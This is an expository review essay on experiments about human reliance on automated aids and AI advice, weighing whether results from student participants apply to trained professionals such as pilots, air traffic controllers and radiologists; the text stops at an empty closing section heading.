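# Students and trained professionals as participants in experiments on reliance on automation

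## What reliance experiments measure and who takes part in them

Automated aids do part of the watching and deciding in many skilled jobs. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, alerting software warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are converging, and image-analysis programs mark suspicious spots on mammograms or suitcase X-rays. Researchers use the term reliance when people let such an aid do or decide part of a task instead of doing or checking it themselves. Reliance is usually sensible, because a good aid saves effort and catches things that people overlook. It becomes a problem when the aid fails and the person working with it doesn't notice. Since the early 1990s, psychologists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have run experiments to find out how often that happens and under what conditions.

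Many of these experiments used university students as participants, although engineers design the aids for pilots, controllers, clinicians and security screeners. If students miss a failed alarm in a laboratory, that result may largely apply to pilots if people of every background monitor machines in much the same way, but it may apply very little if years in a cockpit change how a person monitors them. Judging this requires knowing what the students were doing in the laboratory and what the researchers counted as a miss.

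### How a reliance experiment works

The researcher chooses a task that a person could do unaided, such as watching gauges or sorting X-rays, and adds an aid that does part of it well but not perfectly. Before the session, the researcher fixes when the aid will miss a real problem, raise a false alarm, or recommend the wrong answer. Participants practise and then work through a session in which most of the aid's output is typically correct. The researcher records how they respond to the planned failures, such as whether they press a key, how many seconds they take, whether they open the raw data before agreeing, and what final diagnosis they enter. Other participants, or the same ones in another session, do the task without the aid. Without that comparison, a missed failure might only show that the failure was hard to see.

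Much of the work on monitoring uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program from NASA. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*, describe a screen with several windows, each with a task that resembles part of an aircraft crew's work in flight. In one window, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a dotted rectangle. In another, eight one-way pumps connect six fuel tanks. Two of the tanks drain at 800 units a minute by default, and the participant must keep each of them near 2,500 units by switching pumps on and off, sometimes working around a broken pump. Voice messages over headphones imitate air traffic control, and the participant must retune a radio on hearing the callsign NGT504 and ignore messages for other callsigns.

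The remaining window simulates instrument monitoring. It has two warning lights and four dials whose pointers wobble around the midpoint. From time to time, the centre of a pointer's movement shifts one step up or down, and the participant should press the key for that dial. A correct press returns the pointer to the middle and lights a yellow bar. If the participant doesn't respond, the fault disappears after an interval set by the experimenter. A script file controls the timing, so every participant can face the same events in the same order.

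To study reliance, researchers present the dials as engine gauges and have an automated routine monitor them and correct any drift. The participant steers and manages fuel by hand. At scripted moments the routine fails to correct a drift, and the participant either steps in or doesn't. The manual tasks matter because people neglect an automated task mainly when other work competes for their attention.

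The battery's tasks have changed little since 1992, so participants today may see much the same screen as participants did then. NASA later rewrote the battery for Windows. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance and Workload Research* (2011) describes the new version as having essentially the same tasks, with separate modes for training and testing. Vogl and colleagues (2024) describe a US Army version that keeps the four original subtasks.

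In experiments on AI advice, the participant usually sees a case, gives an answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 followed steps like these, while a few showed the case and the advice together. In seven of the 22, the researchers simulated the advice instead of using a working AI. Simulation gives researchers full control over when the advice is wrong, but makes the experiment somewhat less realistic.

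### Complacency, bias and their measures

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and so missing more failures or noticing them later than one would when doing the same task by hand. For example, a pilot is complacent if she leaves an automated fuel display unchecked for ten minutes and so finds a leak much later than she would have by reading the gauges herself.

Researchers disagree about how to establish that someone monitored an automated system "too little". Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions of complacency share three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some optimum or norm, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only from an actual error. Merritt and colleagues think this is somewhat circular, because the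 assumed outcome becomes part of the definition. It also has the odd consequence that an operator who never checks the system but is lucky enough to avoid an error isn't complacent. Other researchers compare how often a person looks with how often they ought to look. Eye-tracking equipment makes it easy to measure how often someone looks, but deciding how often they should is harder, because it may be rational to seldom check an aid that hardly ever fails.

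Automation bias means using an aid's output instead of checking the other available evidence. For example, a radiologist reads the program's "no finding" and doesn't open last year's scan. This bias can lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the aid didn't report it. A nurse might miss a patient's deterioration because the monitor raises no alarm and she doesn't look at the readings that show it. The bias can also lead to a commission error, which is following a wrong recommendation despite contradictory evidence or without checking. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because the aid reports that it is on fire, even though the engine's temperature gauge reads normal.

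Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use "bias" and "complacency" interchangeably for simplicity. They note that some researchers stress the different causes of the two, while others, such as Parasuraman and Manzey in their 2010 review, see largely the same attentional and decision-making mechanisms behind both. The distinction is still useful in practice because experiments on complacency mostly record whether people watch a process over time, while experiments on bias mostly record what people decide about a case. A group of professionals could easily differ from students in one respect and not in the other.

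Studies of alarms also distinguish compliance from reliance in a narrow sense. Compliance is acting when the aid raises an alarm, as when a controller turns an aircraft because the conflict alert has sounded. Reliance in the narrow sense is taking no action when the aid is silent, as when the controller leaves two aircraft on their headings because no alert has sounded. A person can show a lot of one and little of the other. For example, someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast may ignore the alarm but still sleep soundly when it is quiet. An experiment whose aid misses faults but never raises a false alarm tests reliance in the narrow sense and can't show whether people would follow a false alarm.

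Research on AI advice commonly distinguishes over-reliance, accepting the advice when it is wrong, from under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right. A student who drops a correct answer because the program disagreed has over-relied, and one who keeps a wrong answer after the program gave the correct one has under-relied. Raees and Papangelis observe that studies concentrate on over-reliance and somewhat neglect under-reliance.

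Researchers measure these behaviours in several ways. The most common measure in the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed is agreement with wrong recommendations. When participants estimate a quantity, researchers can compute the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from first to final estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the aid's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the aid, and 1 means they adopted its figure. The measure doesn't show whether people were right to change their estimates.

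Two of the common metrics that Raees and Papangelis list correct this by taking into account the participant's unaided answer. Relative AI reliance is calculated from cases in which the participant was wrong at first and the aid was right, and is the share in which the participant switched to the right answer. If that happened in 15 of 20 such cases, the value is 0.75. Relative self-reliance is calculated from cases in which the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong, and is the share in which the participant kept the right answer. The difference from plain agreement is important when students and professionals take the same test, because a participant who agrees with a wrong aid may have been about to make the same mistake anyway, and students, who know less, will be in that position more often.

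### Three kinds of experience

In this literature, "experienced" can mean having domain expertise, skill at the experimental task, or system experience. Domain expertise is trained skill in the work itself, such as flying or reading mammograms, with or without an aid. System experience is familiarity with the particular aid, including how and when it fails.

An airline captain with 10,000 flight hours who sits down at the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for the first time has domain expertise but no skill at the experimental task. She doesn't yet know which key belongs to which dial or which pump feeds which tank. She has also never seen the automated routine fail, so she can't tell whether its failures are rare, come in runs, or affect one dial more than the others. A student who has done several practice sessions is ahead of her in both task skill and experience with the automation. Such a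 student is a trained novice, a participant without professional background whom the researchers have taught the task before testing. If the captain then misses as many failures as the student, that doesn't necessarily show that flying experience is useless against complacency, because little of what she knows may have applied to the task.

System experience is just as specific, since the captain's intimate knowledge is limited to her own aircraft's autopilot. However, Romeo and Conti cite work by Duan and colleagues (2024) suggesting that users transfer the trust they have learned with one AI system to the next.

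Some recent studies record the kinds of experience separately. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants filled in a survey about their skill in the domain, their skill in using AI and their experience with the tool before they began an open-ended data analysis with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Neither a person nor a model could complete the task adequately alone in the 30 minutes allowed. Most studies record less. Raees and Papangelis note that when researchers measure skill with AI systems at all, they mostly do so once, by self-report. Many studies don't report it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 121 studies of systems that explain their output, found that 57 gave participants' level of domain knowledge and only 34 gave their knowledge of AI.

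The word "expert" covers an equally wide range of people. In aviation it can mean a pilot with a few hundred flight hours or one with decades of service, and in other settings some months on the job have been enough. The medical and business studies that Romeo and Conti collected vary as widely. One compared 15 cardiology fellows, who are doctors still in specialist training, with 15 physicians who were not fellows. Another used radiologists as its high-expertise group and other physicians as its lower one, so a physician with thirty years in general practice would have ranked below a newly qualified radiologist. A third recruited 27 radiologists and classed some of them as inexperienced. Other studies recruited 150 senior executives to judge research investments, or 210 nurses and physicians to assess wounds. A claim that "experts" do or don't follow wrong advice is therefore hard to interpret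 without knowing who the experts were and whom the researchers compared them with.

### Students, online workers and professionals

The most recent count of participants comes from Raees and Papangelis. They searched for experiments since 2018 that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance on AI by behaviour, not by questionnaire alone, and 22 met their criteria. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through websites, and two used people who worked in the domain or with AI. Samples averaged about 309 people but varied widely. Half of the papers listed lay participants, or tasks remote from the participants' expertise and stakes, as a limitation.

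Older reviews also found that few studies use domain experts as participants. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* that most studies chose high-stakes fields such as medicine, justice and finance. They found that many of the tasks call for domain expertise, but "experts are seldom the subjects of study". *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers experiments with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an AI's classification. At least 61.8% of those experiments used lay people and 8.8% used domain experts. Another 16.2% did not report who took part, and the reviewers presume that these were lay people too.

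Lay participants are suitable when a task needs no professional expertise. In 69.1% of the saliency-map studies, the pictures showed everyday things that anyone can classify, so lay participants were not standing in for professionals. The mismatch arises when a student or an online worker plays a doctor or a judge. Raees and Papangelis's finding that 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise is therefore more informative than their headcount. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticize research on reliance more broadly for largely overlooking realistic decision-making.

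Professionals do take part in these experiments, however, and how rare they seem depends on how a review finds its studies. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024), in *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, searched for controlled experiments on experts and found 44 articles since 2018. Of the 121 studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, 57 reported domain knowledge, and 35 of those used domain experts. That is a majority of the studies that reported it but only 29% of the total, and researchers who recruit experts are presumably keen to mention it. Romeo and Conti included "professional" in their search terms, which helps explain why their collection includes so many clinicians. Raees and Papangelis drew mostly on human-computer interaction conferences, where online samples are common.

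These reviews mostly group students with other lay participants, so they give no separate share for students. Parasuraman and Manzey noted in 2010, without giving a count, that the early studies of automation complacency used college students. Since then much of the recruiting has moved online, and crowd work is now common enough in this field to have its own review. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which reviews how researchers pay their participants, covers only studies in which crowd workers act as the decision-maker and excludes those that rely solely on an organisation's employees or a university's students.

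Researchers recruit students and online workers largely for practical reasons. Students are on campus and have free hours between lectures, and many psychology departments give them course credit for taking part, so a researcher with a small budget can fill a laboratory within weeks. Online workers are cheap and even quicker to recruit. Merritt and colleagues paid 500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform $0.50 each to answer 60 questions about their attitudes to automation, a total of $250 before any fees. After removing 16 people for signs of careless answering and nine as statistical outliers, they had 475 left. Hiring that many air traffic controllers would cost far more. Controllers also work shifts, their employers have to release them, and there may be too few near the laboratory to fill an experiment's groups. In 1992, Comstock and Arnegard listed "freedom to use non-pilot test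 subjects" among the advantages of their battery.

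## The case for using students

Researchers recruit students because it is convenient, but convenience doesn't justify drawing conclusions about pilots from what students do. Defenders of the practice make the better arguments that complacency has the same cause in everyone, that many experiments test causes rather than estimate how professionals perform, and that students are sometimes the more suitable participants.

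### Limited attention

People can attend closely to only a few things at once. In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the drifting target visibly wanders off if a participant neglects it, while neglecting the automated gauges usually has no visible effect. She can therefore improve her steering by checking the gauges less, but she is then looking elsewhere when the automation fails.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) bases its explanation on this competition for attention. They concluded from earlier experiments that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Their model also includes a feedback loop in which each stretch without a failure makes checking seem unnecessary, so the person checks even less. Noticing a failure makes her check more again. Inattention can also produce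 automation bias, even in someone who looks at the other evidence but doesn't really take it in.

This explanation does not depend on a person's occupation. It requires only limited attention, other work that suffers when neglected, and automation that usually works. It therefore predicts complacency in any group handling several tasks at once, and much less of it when people only have to watch the automation. If the explanation is right, researchers can study complacency in students without recruiting professionals.

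However, the explanation is better at predicting that complacency will occur than at predicting how much. Load depends on the person as well as on the number of tasks. A pilot who has steered aircraft for years may hold the target steady with little effort and have attention left for the gauges, while a student struggles with the same joystick. But the pilot may also have spent thousands of uneventful hours with autopilots, which should make her check less if the feedback loop works as described. We can't tell from limited attention alone which influence is stronger, and Parasuraman and Manzey also include personal characteristics in their model.

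Inattention also explains commission errors less fully than it explains missed gauges. If an aid falsely reports an engine fire, a student who doesn't know what temperature a fire would produce can study the gauge carefully and still not notice that it contradicts the aid. She makes the same error as an inattentive pilot, but paying more attention wouldn't have prevented it.

### Testing a theory and estimating a population value

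An airline that wants to estimate how many of its pilots would miss a failed fuel display needs to test its pilots or people very like them. But a psychologist can use students to test the theory that competing manual work causes people to neglect automation. She can randomly assign some students to monitor the automation alone and others to steer at the same time. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if the second group misses clearly more failures, she can attribute the difference to the steering.

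The psychologist Douglas Mook defended such experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). External validity is the extent to which a causal finding holds for other people, settings, times and measures. Mook argued that critics often fault an experiment for failing to generalize to real life when the researcher never meant it to. The researcher may be testing what a theory predicts for the laboratory, or showing that something can happen even if it rarely does. He also argued that artificial conditions can sometimes make a finding more convincing. For example, a designer might assume that people who are told to watch a gauge will watch it. If students in a quiet room miss failures even though they know a researcher is recording every response, the result casts doubt on that assumption.

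Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, likewise argued that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when researchers test theory. Basil, in *Student Samples in Research*, is doubtful about descriptive studies that use students to draw conclusions about a whole population. For causal studies, Basil advises researchers to consider whether the proposed mechanism varies with the sample.

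The political scientists Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, add that critics worry too much about who takes part in an experiment compared with its other artificial features. They cite research on political messages, which seemed to sway people strongly until another team let participants choose whether to receive them. The effect then became much weaker, and giving people no choice had distorted the results more than using students had. The same could happen in research on automation. A researcher who replaces students with airline captains, but keeps a short session in which the automation fails every few minutes, has made only the participants more realistic. Druckman and Kam think it matters more that participants take the task seriously than that the task resembles their daily lives.

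This is a good defence of student experiments as tests of theory. The theory that everyone neglects automation under load would be wrong if students didn't. But if students do neglect it, the result fits both that theory and a narrower one, that only inexperienced people do. Researchers have to test experienced people to distinguish between the two.

Much of the interest in complacency is also practical. An engineer deciding whether a cockpit needs a second alarm has to know roughly how often pilots would miss the first. Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about research on AI advice. They accept experiments with online workers as a way to study human-AI decision-making in general, but want researchers to measure reliance in domain users too.

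### When a student sample misleads

Druckman and Kam explain that a student sample gives a misleading estimate of a treatment effect only if the effect varies with some trait and students also differ from the target population on that trait. Students are younger than airline captains, but the age difference doesn't matter if automation affects younger and older people equally. Automation might affect tired people more, but the average effect in students would still hold for captains if the two groups were equally tired.

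In an invented example, researchers count how many of 100 gauge faults people miss when they monitor the gauges by hand, and how many they miss when an automated routine is supposed to catch the faults but doesn't. The effect of the automation is the difference between the two counts. The table gives the results for three groups, both if the effect is the same at every skill level and if it shrinks as skill increases.

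| Participants | Missed by hand | Missed with automation, if the effect is constant | Missed with automation, if the effect shrinks with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Trainee pilots | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| Airline captains | 10 | 30 | 14 |

If the effect is constant, automation adds 20 misses in every group. A researcher who tests only students will report 20, which is also correct for captains, even though captains miss far fewer faults overall. If the effect shrinks with experience, automation adds 20 misses for students, 12 for trainees and only 4 for captains. The researcher will still report 20, which is five times the true figure for captains. Because the students' results are identical in both cases, testing more students would make the researcher more certain of the 20 but couldn't reveal which case is true.

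Whether an effect is the same for students and captains depends on whether the researcher expresses it as a number of faults or as a proportion. With automation, the students' misses rose from 30 faults to 50, an increase of 20 faults, or two-thirds. Captains missed 10 faults without automation, so they would miss 30 with it if their misses also rose by 20, but only about 17 if their misses rose by two-thirds.

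Druckman and Kam ran a simulation on the same principle. They imagined a persuasive message whose effect is 5 − 5*Z*, where *Z* is the firmness of a person's existing opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. A sample's average effect is therefore 5 minus five times its average firmness. They created three samples of 200 people and repeated the analysis of each 1,000 times. The average effect was 4.5 in the "student" sample, where 90% of people had a firmness of 0 and the rest had a firmness of 1. It was 2.5 in a sample centred on the middle of the scale, and 0.5 in a sample representing political activists, 90% of whom had a firmness of 1.

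Druckman and Kam then corrected the error by allowing the effect to vary with firmness in their statistical model. The estimates from all three samples were then correct on average, including those from the student sample, because a tenth of the students had firm opinions. They conclude that a researcher who models how the effect varies needs only a little variation in firmness in the sample.

This remedy doesn't work as well for professional expertise. A class of undergraduates will include some people with firm political opinions, but probably nobody with 10,000 flight hours. Druckman and Kam accept that their method fails when a sample has virtually no variation in the relevant trait. A researcher could instead check whether automation has less effect on the students who are best at the task, but applying the result to airline captains would still require a long extrapolation.

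Druckman and Kam's other reassurance has the same limitation. In a US survey, they found that students resembled the general public in partisanship, ideology, social trust and other respects, but not in political knowledge. This helps political scientists, who often want to generalize to the public, but airlines and hospitals select and train people so that they will differ from the public. Druckman and Kam discuss a 2006 experiment by Mintz and colleagues in which students and military officers made different decisions about counterterrorism, but object that it didn't establish whether expertise, age, accountability or gender was responsible. The objection is fair, but an engineer designing a system for officers would still want to know about the difference.

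Druckman and Kam would put the burden of proof on critics, who should name the trait that makes students unsuitable. Other researchers doubt that constant effects are a sensible default. *Generalizability Crisis Meets Heterogeneity Revolution* quotes Bryan and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that most treatment effects vary. This variation makes students misleading only if the effect varies with something that separates them from the target population. In research on automation, an easy candidate is domain expertise, which students lack. It could affect both how demanding the manual tasks are and whether a person can recognize a wrong recommendation. It therefore seems too generous to assume a constant effect until someone disproves it.

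### Training students for systems that have no experts

Students can also be the better participants for some purposes. *On the Appropriate Participant Expertise for Display Evaluation Studies* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2023) makes this case for air traffic control. Researchers have limited access to controllers and would rather not use it up on early prototypes, and larger groups of students improve statistical power. An experiment usually presents only a few situations and requires only a fraction of what a controller knows, so researchers may be able to teach students what they need beforehand.

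Researchers can also simplify the task. Van Paassen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants used a mouse and menus to direct air traffic through a simplified sector. Participants didn't need to know radio phraseology or allow for wind, which removed two of a controller's usual advantages.

Researchers can control students' experience with an automated aid by giving them all the same instructions, the same practice and the same number of encounters with the aid's failures. Professionals arrive with different histories on different equipment, which researchers can't undo. Druckman and Kam add that students are used to following instructions and that modest payments motivate them, which helps when a task is complicated or abstract.

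The argument is strongest for systems that nobody uses yet. Air traffic controllers today mostly give pilots instructions about speed, heading and altitude. In one future design that van Paassen and colleagues discuss, the controller would instead edit each aircraft's planned path through space and time. The automation would highlight where two aircraft would come too close and display the changes that would keep them apart. Controllers would probably still be better than non-experts at judging whether an aircraft can fly a given path, but most of the work would be new to them. Van Paassen and colleagues conclude that non-experts can carry out the initial evaluations. Experts might even obscure the design's merits by ignoring the new support and working as they have learned to.

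Still, Van Paassen and colleagues acknowledge that training for many expert jobs takes several years, and that no training before an experiment can approximate senior expertise, which takes at least a decade. They also warn that testing novices may exaggerate the difference between two displays. A novice who can't spot a conflict unaided will do much better with a display that points it out, while an expert might manage with either. The effect could therefore shrink with experts, as it does in the invented example.

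Whether professionals' old habits are a problem also depends on the question. They get in the way if a designer wants to know whether a display can work for people who use it as intended. But an air traffic organization that wants to know what will happen when it installs the display next spring needs to take those habits into account, because its current controllers will use it. No controller has ten years' experience with the new system yet, and neither students nor current controllers are an ideal substitute for one who does.

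AI tools raise the same difficulty, since nobody has years of experience with a new model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless advises researchers to specify whether their findings are meant to apply to novices or expert practitioners, and lists heavy reliance on convenience samples as a threat to external validity.

### The premise behind the arguments

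These arguments justify applying student results to professionals only if the effect of automation doesn't depend much on domain knowledge. That is more plausible for tasks that take little training. A student can learn in minutes to notice that a pointer has moved off centre, and a captain's years of flying may add little to that skill. But judging whether a shadow on a mammogram is a tumour takes years to learn, so a student who accepts a program's wrong answer may have been unable to tell that it was wrong.

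## The case for testing trained professionals

A radiologist can read a mammogram before she looks at the program's answer, so if the program is wrong, she has her own opinion to compare with it. Students usually lack such an opinion, and much of the case for testing professionals rests on this difference. The other arguments concern how training affects perception, what people learn about machines at work, and whether a laboratory task requires professional expertise at all.

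### An opinion to check against

Suppose people sort X-rays by whether they show a tumour, and an aid classifies 85% of them correctly. A student who is right 60% of the time on her own does much better by copying the aid. An expert who is right 90% of the time does worse by copying it, unless she can tell which images the aid gets wrong. The table gives average results for 100 images, assuming that the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the person's.

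| | Student | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers if she ignores the aid | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers if she always copies the aid | 85 | 85 |
| Images on which she and the aid disagree | 43 | 22 |
| Disagreements in which the aid is right | 34 | 8.5 |
| Correct answers if she always knows whom to believe | 94 | 98.5 |

By copying the aid every time, the student gives up nine correct answers of her own, which researchers would usually count as over-reliance. But she can't tell which nine they are, so copying is her most sensible choice. If she tried to be more critical by rejecting the aid's answer in nine disagreements picked at random, she would get about 80 answers right instead of 85. The expert is right in 13.5 of her 22 disagreements with the aid, so she should normally keep her own answer and switch only for a specific reason.

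In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid when the two disagree. A person over-relies if that probability is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. They also distinguish losses caused by following the aid too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases.

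Expertise should mainly help people judge when to follow advice and when to override it, and researchers can't learn much about that ability from participants who lack it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 67.8% of correct advice with one interface and 77.4% with a second, but they overrode 43.8% of wrong advice with the first and 35.4% with the second. With the second interface, they followed the AI more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Testing whether an interface helps people catch errors requires participants who are capable of catching them.

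A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, fits this argument. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, people using the AI did better still, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, people using it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. However, the type of participant made no significant difference, so skill at the task may matter more than occupation. In a newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Lower skill alone does not easily explain this, because less skilled people have more to gain from a good aid. Differences in effort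 or in the tasks could explain it.

An independent opinion helps people only if they use it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave crowd workers a simulated aid that mislabelled four out of five pictures of two similar woodpeckers. Participants without the aid could tell the birds apart, but those who saw its answers did significantly worse unless a note warned them about this weakness.

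Professional training also doesn't guarantee better judgment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether tutors had praised their students effectively. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the lay people 71.4%. The AI was right 80% of the time. The lay people followed it more than the tutors did. Its wrong answers misled them more often, but they still scored higher over the whole experiment.

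### What training changes

A student can learn which key belongs to which dial in an hour, but not how to recognize the patterns an experienced operator sees. Van Paassen and colleagues cite Chase and Simon's 1973 research on chess, which attributed much of expert players' skill to a vast memory for arrangements of pieces. An expert can see a position as a few familiar groups, while a beginner sees two dozen separate pieces. Experienced air traffic controllers likewise recognize the flow of traffic through a sector and handle flights in groups, while novices handle each aircraft separately.

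Experts also know where to look. Wickens and Dehais (2019), in *Expertise in Aviation*, report that experienced pilots mostly glance at instruments more briefly but more often than novices do, and look more at those that show what the aircraft is about to do. They also tend to make better decisions when the weather worsens, largely because they look for the relevant cues and know how to interpret them. This knowledge should help experts catch a faulty aid, for example by recognizing that a fuel reading within the normal range is far too high after three hours of flight.

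Practice frees attention as well. In one study that Wickens and Dehais describe, flight instructors handled an extra task while flying better than student pilots did. But a task becomes automatic only if the same action reliably produces the same result, as it does when steering through calm air. Deciding whether to turn back depends on the weather, the remaining fuel and conditions at other airports, and it stays demanding no matter how experienced the pilot is. Experience may leave a pilot more attention for checking an aid, but weighing its advice will still take effort.

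People with different training may also use the same aid differently, even if it helps all of them. Van Paassen and colleagues discuss a display that shows which combinations of speed and heading would keep an aircraft clear of surrounding traffic. Novices, intermediates and expert controllers all improved with it. The less experienced participants used it for guidance, and sometimes chose solutions with narrower safety margins than the experts would consider. The experts worked out their own solutions and used the display to confirm them. The experts would presumably be more likely to notice if the display were wrong, but average scores with a working display would not reveal that difference.

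### What professionals bring from work

Years of uneventful flights may lead an airline pilot to check an automated aid too little in a laboratory experiment. Similarly, Wickens and Dehais note that pilots land after 97% of unstabilized approaches, in which the aircraft's speed or path is outside the proper limits. These landings usually turn out well, so experience does little to discourage pilots from landing this way again.

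Some professionals may have spent years with a poor system. A controller whose conflict alert gives false alarms every day has good reason to doubt alerts in general. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson mention earlier observations in which railway signallers' monitoring appeared to depend on the quality of their automation.

Professional responsibility could also raise or lower reliance. A doctor who is responsible for her patients has a strong reason to check a program's finding, but she also has a reason to accept it if she expects to have to justify overriding a correct recommendation. Some workplace procedures require people to check the raw data before acting, while others require them to act at once, for example when a collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb. Students in a laboratory are not responsible for patients, cannot lose a licence and follow only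 the experimenter's instructions.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes research in which experts tended to follow advice too little and novices too much, including professional forecasters who lost accuracy by discounting an algorithm's advice. If this pattern always held, student results would be an upper limit on how far professionals would follow an aid, but years of uneventful flights could make pilots follow it more than students do. A designer therefore can't correct student results with a safety margin, because she doesn't know whether they are too high or too low.

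### Expertise outside its own setting

Recruiting professionals achieves little if the task is unrelated to their work. *The Importance of Assessing Both Expert and Non-Expert Populations* (Mitroff, Siritzky and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which trainee orthodontists judged the symmetry of faces more accurately than undergraduates and aviation security officers did. The three groups performed alike when they judged the symmetry of dot patterns.

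A professional's expertise can be specific to a particular workplace, kind of experience or display. According to Wickens and Dehais, the time an air traffic controller has spent at a particular facility is one of the best predictors of her expertise, because each airspace has its quirks. They also cite a study in which pilots' time flying in bad weather, rather than their total flight hours, predicted good decisions about weather. Van Paassen and colleagues warn that just rearranging the information on a screen can quickly remove an expert's advantage in finding it. But some skills carry over to other tasks. Mitroff and colleagues cite a study in which security officers had an advantage over students in a general visual search task.

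In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) designed a task in which professional knowledge was useless. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each an invented drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was wrong, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, but still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They also rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

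Anonymous internet users made the same mistake in an earlier study. The result is evidence against the idea that medical training makes people generally good at learning from evidence that contradicts an AI. It doesn't show whether a cardiologist would reject bad advice about a heart drug she prescribes every week.

A study that finds no difference between students and professionals is therefore ambiguous. Expertise may have no effect on reliance, or the task may have given the professionals no chance to use theirs, as may be the case for the airline captain performing the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Comparing how the two groups perform without the aid helps to distinguish these explanations. If professionals do clearly better without the aid but miss as many of its failures, they had relevant skill, but it didn't help them catch the failures. If they do no better without the aid, like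 the tutors whom Chen and colleagues tested, the comparison is weak evidence about expertise.

Crude measures can also miss a real difference between novices and professionals. In *Train driving simulator studies*, Large, Golightly and Taylor reanalysed an experiment with seven experienced train drivers and 13 novices who had received about an hour's training. The groups had looked alike on speeding, which was rare, and on passing signals at danger, which nobody did. But the novices controlled their speed much more erratically. The standard deviation of their acceleration was 0.139 m/s², compared with 0.092 m/s² for the experienced drivers.

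### Which part of the task needs knowledge

An intermediate view is that the choice between students and professionals depends on which part of the task needs knowledge. Van Paassen and colleagues propose dividing a task into steps, which are noticing that something needs attention, gathering information, identifying the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. At each step, researchers ask whether a novice could learn enough before the experiment, and whether the laboratory is enough like the workplace for experts to use what they know.

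One of their examples is a 2005 experiment in which participants saw two aircraft at a time and pressed a key to classify the conflict between them. They did not have to find the pair in a crowded sector or decide what to do about the conflict. Differences in altitude consistently affected how long experts and non-experts took, although the non-experts were somewhat slower and varied more on difficult cases.

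By the same reasoning, trained students can stand in for pilots in an experiment that tests whether people check a gauge anyone could read. They are poor substitutes if participants have to work out whether the reading contradicts the aid's diagnosis. Pilots often have to do both in a real failure, so an experiment with students could accurately predict whether pilots will check the gauge but still be a poor guide to whether they will understand the reading.

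Lau and Boring (2022), in *Toward a Consequential Validity Perspective for Selecting Participant Groups*, doubt that general rules for choosing participants exist, because the validity of a result depends on the decision it informs. They discuss a style of control-room display that researchers have tested mainly with students and a small simulated plant. They think the evidence better supports installing it in a new nuclear plant, where operators will train on it from the start, than in an existing one, where habits from the old displays could impair performance for a long time.

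Evidence could settle much of this disagreement. If limited attention explains most complacency, automation should cause about as many additional misses among professionals using realistic equipment as among students. If professional experience changes reliance more generally, the groups should differ even on simple gauges, as long as the professionals work in a familiar setting. On the intermediate view, the groups should perform similarly when anyone could recognize the failure, and differ more as recognizing it takes more knowledge. If experts follow an aid less than students do, researchers would also need to find out whether they reject mainly its wrong advice or good and bad advice alike, and whether they check the raw data more often or just understand it better.

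## Whether pilots and controllers also miss automation failures

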